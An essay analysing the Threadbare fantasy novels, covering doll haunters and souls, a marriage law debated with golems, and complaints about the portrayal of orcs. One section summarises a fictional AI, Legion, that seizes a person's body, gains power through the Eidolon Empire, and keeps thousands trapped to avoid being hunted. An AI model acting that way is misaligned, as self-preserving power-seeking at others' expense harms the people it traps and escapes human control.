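A soul inside a soulstone has no body and nothing around it, and according to TV Tropes it eventually goes insane without regular contact with the outside world. It is also at the mercy of whoever holds the stone. When the necromancer Graves offers to store his fellow knights' souls if they die in battle, so that they can settle their affairs with their families, Celia makes him explain what else a necromancer could do to them. She then has him tell the whole squad, who still trust him, so they get a far better explanation than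 Threadbare ever had when he was accepting jobs.

The table draws on the character descriptions on TV Tropes.

| Doll haunter | Before death | New body | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | Princess and knight | Ceramic doll | Loses most of her levels; comes to hate her body |
| Zuula | Half-orc shaman | Doll | Loses most of her levels; does not want to live for ever |
| Garon, her son | Half-orc mercenary | Plush dragon, then minotaur | Loses the violent rage he was born with |
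| Madeline | Vampire | Vampire doll, then wooden dragon | Can take jobs, which she couldn't as a monster |
| Kayin | Assassin turned knight | Cat-girl | Gains the Nine Lives skill; struggles to concentrate |

Celia suffers the most. In the second trilogy she is so distressed by her ceramic body that she considers suicide. She never becomes human again, but talking about it reminds her that she has people she can turn to. Zuula is calmer. She has thought about what living forever would mean and plans to end her life once the mission is over and her family is safe.

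Threadbare has no such trouble, presumably because he has never been anything but a bear. A golem that has never lived before starts with an almost empty mind and grows up in the body it has, whereas a doll haunter arrives with a lifetime of memories of eating, sleeping and growing older. In *Awakening*, the staff who help haunters recover let them choose their own looks, and most choose something between their old face, a younger one and an ideal one. The choice matters because anything that eases the change greatly improves a haunter's chances of survival.

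Seiple seems to assume that a person goes wherever the soul goes. King Melos's five demons were each made with the heart and brain of one of his dead friends, and have that friend's memories but not the soul. One of them, the Inquisitor, has the face and memories of Celia's mother, and kills Celia. The books treat the Inquisitor as an impostor, but treat Garon as the same person even after he changes species twice.

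On the most natural reading of *The Measure of a Man*, a chapter from the second *Threadbare* trilogy, golems that never lived before have souls too. The bear asks his travelling companions whether they all have their soulstones, and everyone nods except the one living human. Those who nod include two toy golems, Buttons and Dracosnack.

### The marriage law

In the same chapter, Threadbare and Dracosnack visit a member of the Council that now governs the country, to ask about its "purity and piety act", which says that only humans may legally marry humans. She is away, so her secretary, Eustace Thrump, defends the law.

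Thrump explains that nobles in Cylvania, the country where the bear lives, often die young. When one dies without an heir, the title can go to the surviving spouse if they were legally married. The Council could not restrict the law to nobles because it had just abolished most of the legal differences between nobles and commoners. Thrump says commoners lose nothing in practice, because most of their marriages are common-law and the Council ignores those. He says they can marry golems or sheep for all he cares, and Threadbare isn't sure he likes being grouped with livestock.

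Dracosnack, who is training as a barrister, then asks what "human" means. Buttons has the Human job because she was built as a human doll, and he asks whether that allows her to marry a human. Thrump objects that she can't have children, and Dracosnack asks whether infertile people have stopped being human. When Threadbare mentions Celia, Thrump says that she "WAS human" before he realizes where the argument is leading. Buttons could also adopt, and Dracosnack has found cases of nobles passing titles to adopted children. Thrump then says that the priests would never bless such a marriage, but Dracosnack cites exceptions to that as well.

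This is one of the funniest arguments in the books, and it seriously undermines the law. But the point about Buttons is a loophole that would help a golem shaped like a woman and not one shaped like a bear, or Dracosnack. The questions about infertility and Celia raise a more basic problem, because they show that Thrump has no definition that covers exactly the people he wants to count.

As Thrump words it, the law would also prevent a human from legally marrying a dwarf, although TV Tropes notes that couples of different races had hardly drawn comment before.

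### Which fears have some ground?

The nobles' worry about titles is reasonable. If a childless lord died at forty, a human widow would hold his title for a few decades and then pass it on, but a golem widow might keep it for centuries. Even if such marriages were rare, titles would keep passing to people who don't die, and very few would ever come back. Threadbare makes a similar point about lifespans in *The Measure of a Man*. When Buttons asks why they should care if farmers gossip about them for a few decades, Threadbare replies that they will be around much longer than that, so people had better get used to them.

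Banning marriages is a poor solution, though, because it leaves adoption open and does nothing about a noble who becomes a doll haunter and never gives up the title. The second problem may be more likely. In *Awakening*, magical crystals are running short because the dwarves are selling so many abroad. The staff have started charging for new bodies, which used to go to people on a volunteer list, so rich people can now buy their way out of dying. A limit on how long anyone may hold a title would deal with all of these cases without anyone having to define a human.

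People also have good reason to be nervous about newly made golems, because their bad luck can endanger the countryside for a few miles around. By the time of Thrump's interview, the Council is holding an emergency discussion about some "madness in the Rumpus Room", where the young golems live.

Followers of the goddess Aeterna disapprove of doll haunters because they are technically undead, but that doesn't make them wicked. One haunter does turn out to be dangerous. Daffodil Copperfield, the charming conjuror who entertains the young golems in *Awakening*, later fakes his own death and causes trouble on behalf of secret backers, according to TV Tropes. But he was doing jobs he prefers not to discuss for very rich nobles long before he had a wooden body.

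A haunter's body needs crystals and other magical materials, and the only soul in it is the haunter's own. The ugliest rumour about haunters, that they draw their power from the souls of sacrificed children, is false. It probably spreads because haunters do depend on soul magic, which necromancers can abuse.

TV Tropes says that this rumour and the belief that golems will become immortal overlords lead to an uprising in favour of a "true heir" to the throne. Corrupt nobles are behind the uprising, and a foreign power, the Eidolon Empire, is using them. The rebels have been fooled, because one of the forces behind that empire is an artificial mind.

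### Legion and Midian

That mind is Legion, one of two artificial intelligences introduced in the prequel trilogy, *Blasphemy Online*. (One of Melos's demons is also called the Legion, but it is a separate character.) The following description is based on TV Tropes, not the novels. Legion wants new experiences and doesn't care who gets hurt in the process. It isn't malicious, but it takes over the body of Pat, a friend of the young hero, Rich. The other intelligence, Midian, cares about humanity and has moral limits on what it will do, which leave it with fewer options than Legion.

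By the second *Threadbare* trilogy, the characters are fighting over the Players, people from our world who came to Generica as a game and got stuck there. The dead Players present the soulstone problem on a much larger scale. They wait in an empty space to be revived, and nobody has been revived for decades. They can hear one another, but by now they hear mostly screaming.

Midian wants to free the Players because Konal is dying, and his death will destroy the world within a few of its centuries. Legion wants them to stay. It used to collect experiences but now builds power and order through the Eidolon Empire, and if the Players got out, people in the real world would start hunting it again. Not wanting to be hunted is ordinary, and Legion might deserve some sympathy if it didn't want thousands of screaming people to stay trapped for its sake.

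Threadbare starts out a little like Legion. Everything is new to him, he learns by trying things, and he rips another toy in half before he knows what ripping does. Unlike Legion, he minds the harm once he understands it. His morals are closer to Midian's, but Midian cares about humanity in general, while Threadbare began by caring about one girl and gradually came to care about a cat, another bear, a vampire, and a fishman.

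Threadbare also sacrifices less than Midian does to act morally. TV Tropes lists several of his friends who began as enemies, including Madeline and Kayin, and they help him win his war. This is an optimistic view of kindness, since he is lucky that so many of the people he spares turn out to be useful.

### Two complaints from readers

Readers can be expected to question how the series treats races, because it argues for a broad idea of who is a person. Fate's Lady, the Goodreads reviewer who saw the orcs as only a "barbarian slave class", attributed that portrayal to fear of Black people.

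The family at the center of the orcs' story doesn't fit the "slave" half of that. Zuula is a powerful shaman married to Mordecai, the human who teaches Celia to be a scout. She foresees the attack that will kill her, sets a trap and fights, then stays for years as a ghost to protect Garon. She and Garon become two of the bear's main companions, so they have a purpose in the plot.

"Barbarian" is harder to dismiss. Zuula loves destruction and, in *A Small Giant Problem 1*, speaks in broken sentences with "den" and "dey" for "than" and "they", which a reader could easily hear as a stereotype of Black speech. Madeline has a thick comic accent too, so Seiple isn't singling out orcs. But Garon's rage comes from the orc side of his family, and he spends his life resisting it. When he can come back as something else, he does. Zuula is hurt but understands. Seiple gives her feelings some weight,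 but he still wrote a race whose violence is inherited and a sympathetic character who is glad to stop belonging to it.

The other complaint, also on Goodreads, is that the first volume is all mortal danger and has none of the emotional or ethical struggle of a great book. The volume clearly has emotion, since Tawfek complained of too much family drama, but the point about ethics is fair. *A Small Giant Problem 1* describes most of the bear's early life as a fight for survival against the cat, then a horde of rats, then the undead. He is still learning what words are, so he can't be expected to agonise over right and wrong. His worst mistake, the raccants, comes in the second volume.

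The later books contain hard moral problems, but Seiple often hurries past them. In a chapter that is mainly jokes about farting, Threadbare helps kill the giant in the corridor and tells himself that dungeon monsters were perhaps never truly alive. But the narrator has already told readers that these giants are settlers whose ruler found a dungeon core and put her friends into its pillars so that they could feast for ever without working. The dungeon makes them more aggressive and pushes them to act out a script, and most are too weak-minded to resist. They come back after they die, but Threadbare is still killing people who have lost control of themselves.

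The uprising tests Threadbare's good nature further. TV Tropes reports that when somebody tries to kill Celia and stirs up a deadly rebellion, he asks for paper to list the people he means to kill, which alarms his friends. He would be choosing these people by name, whereas the raccants died because of a misunderstanding.
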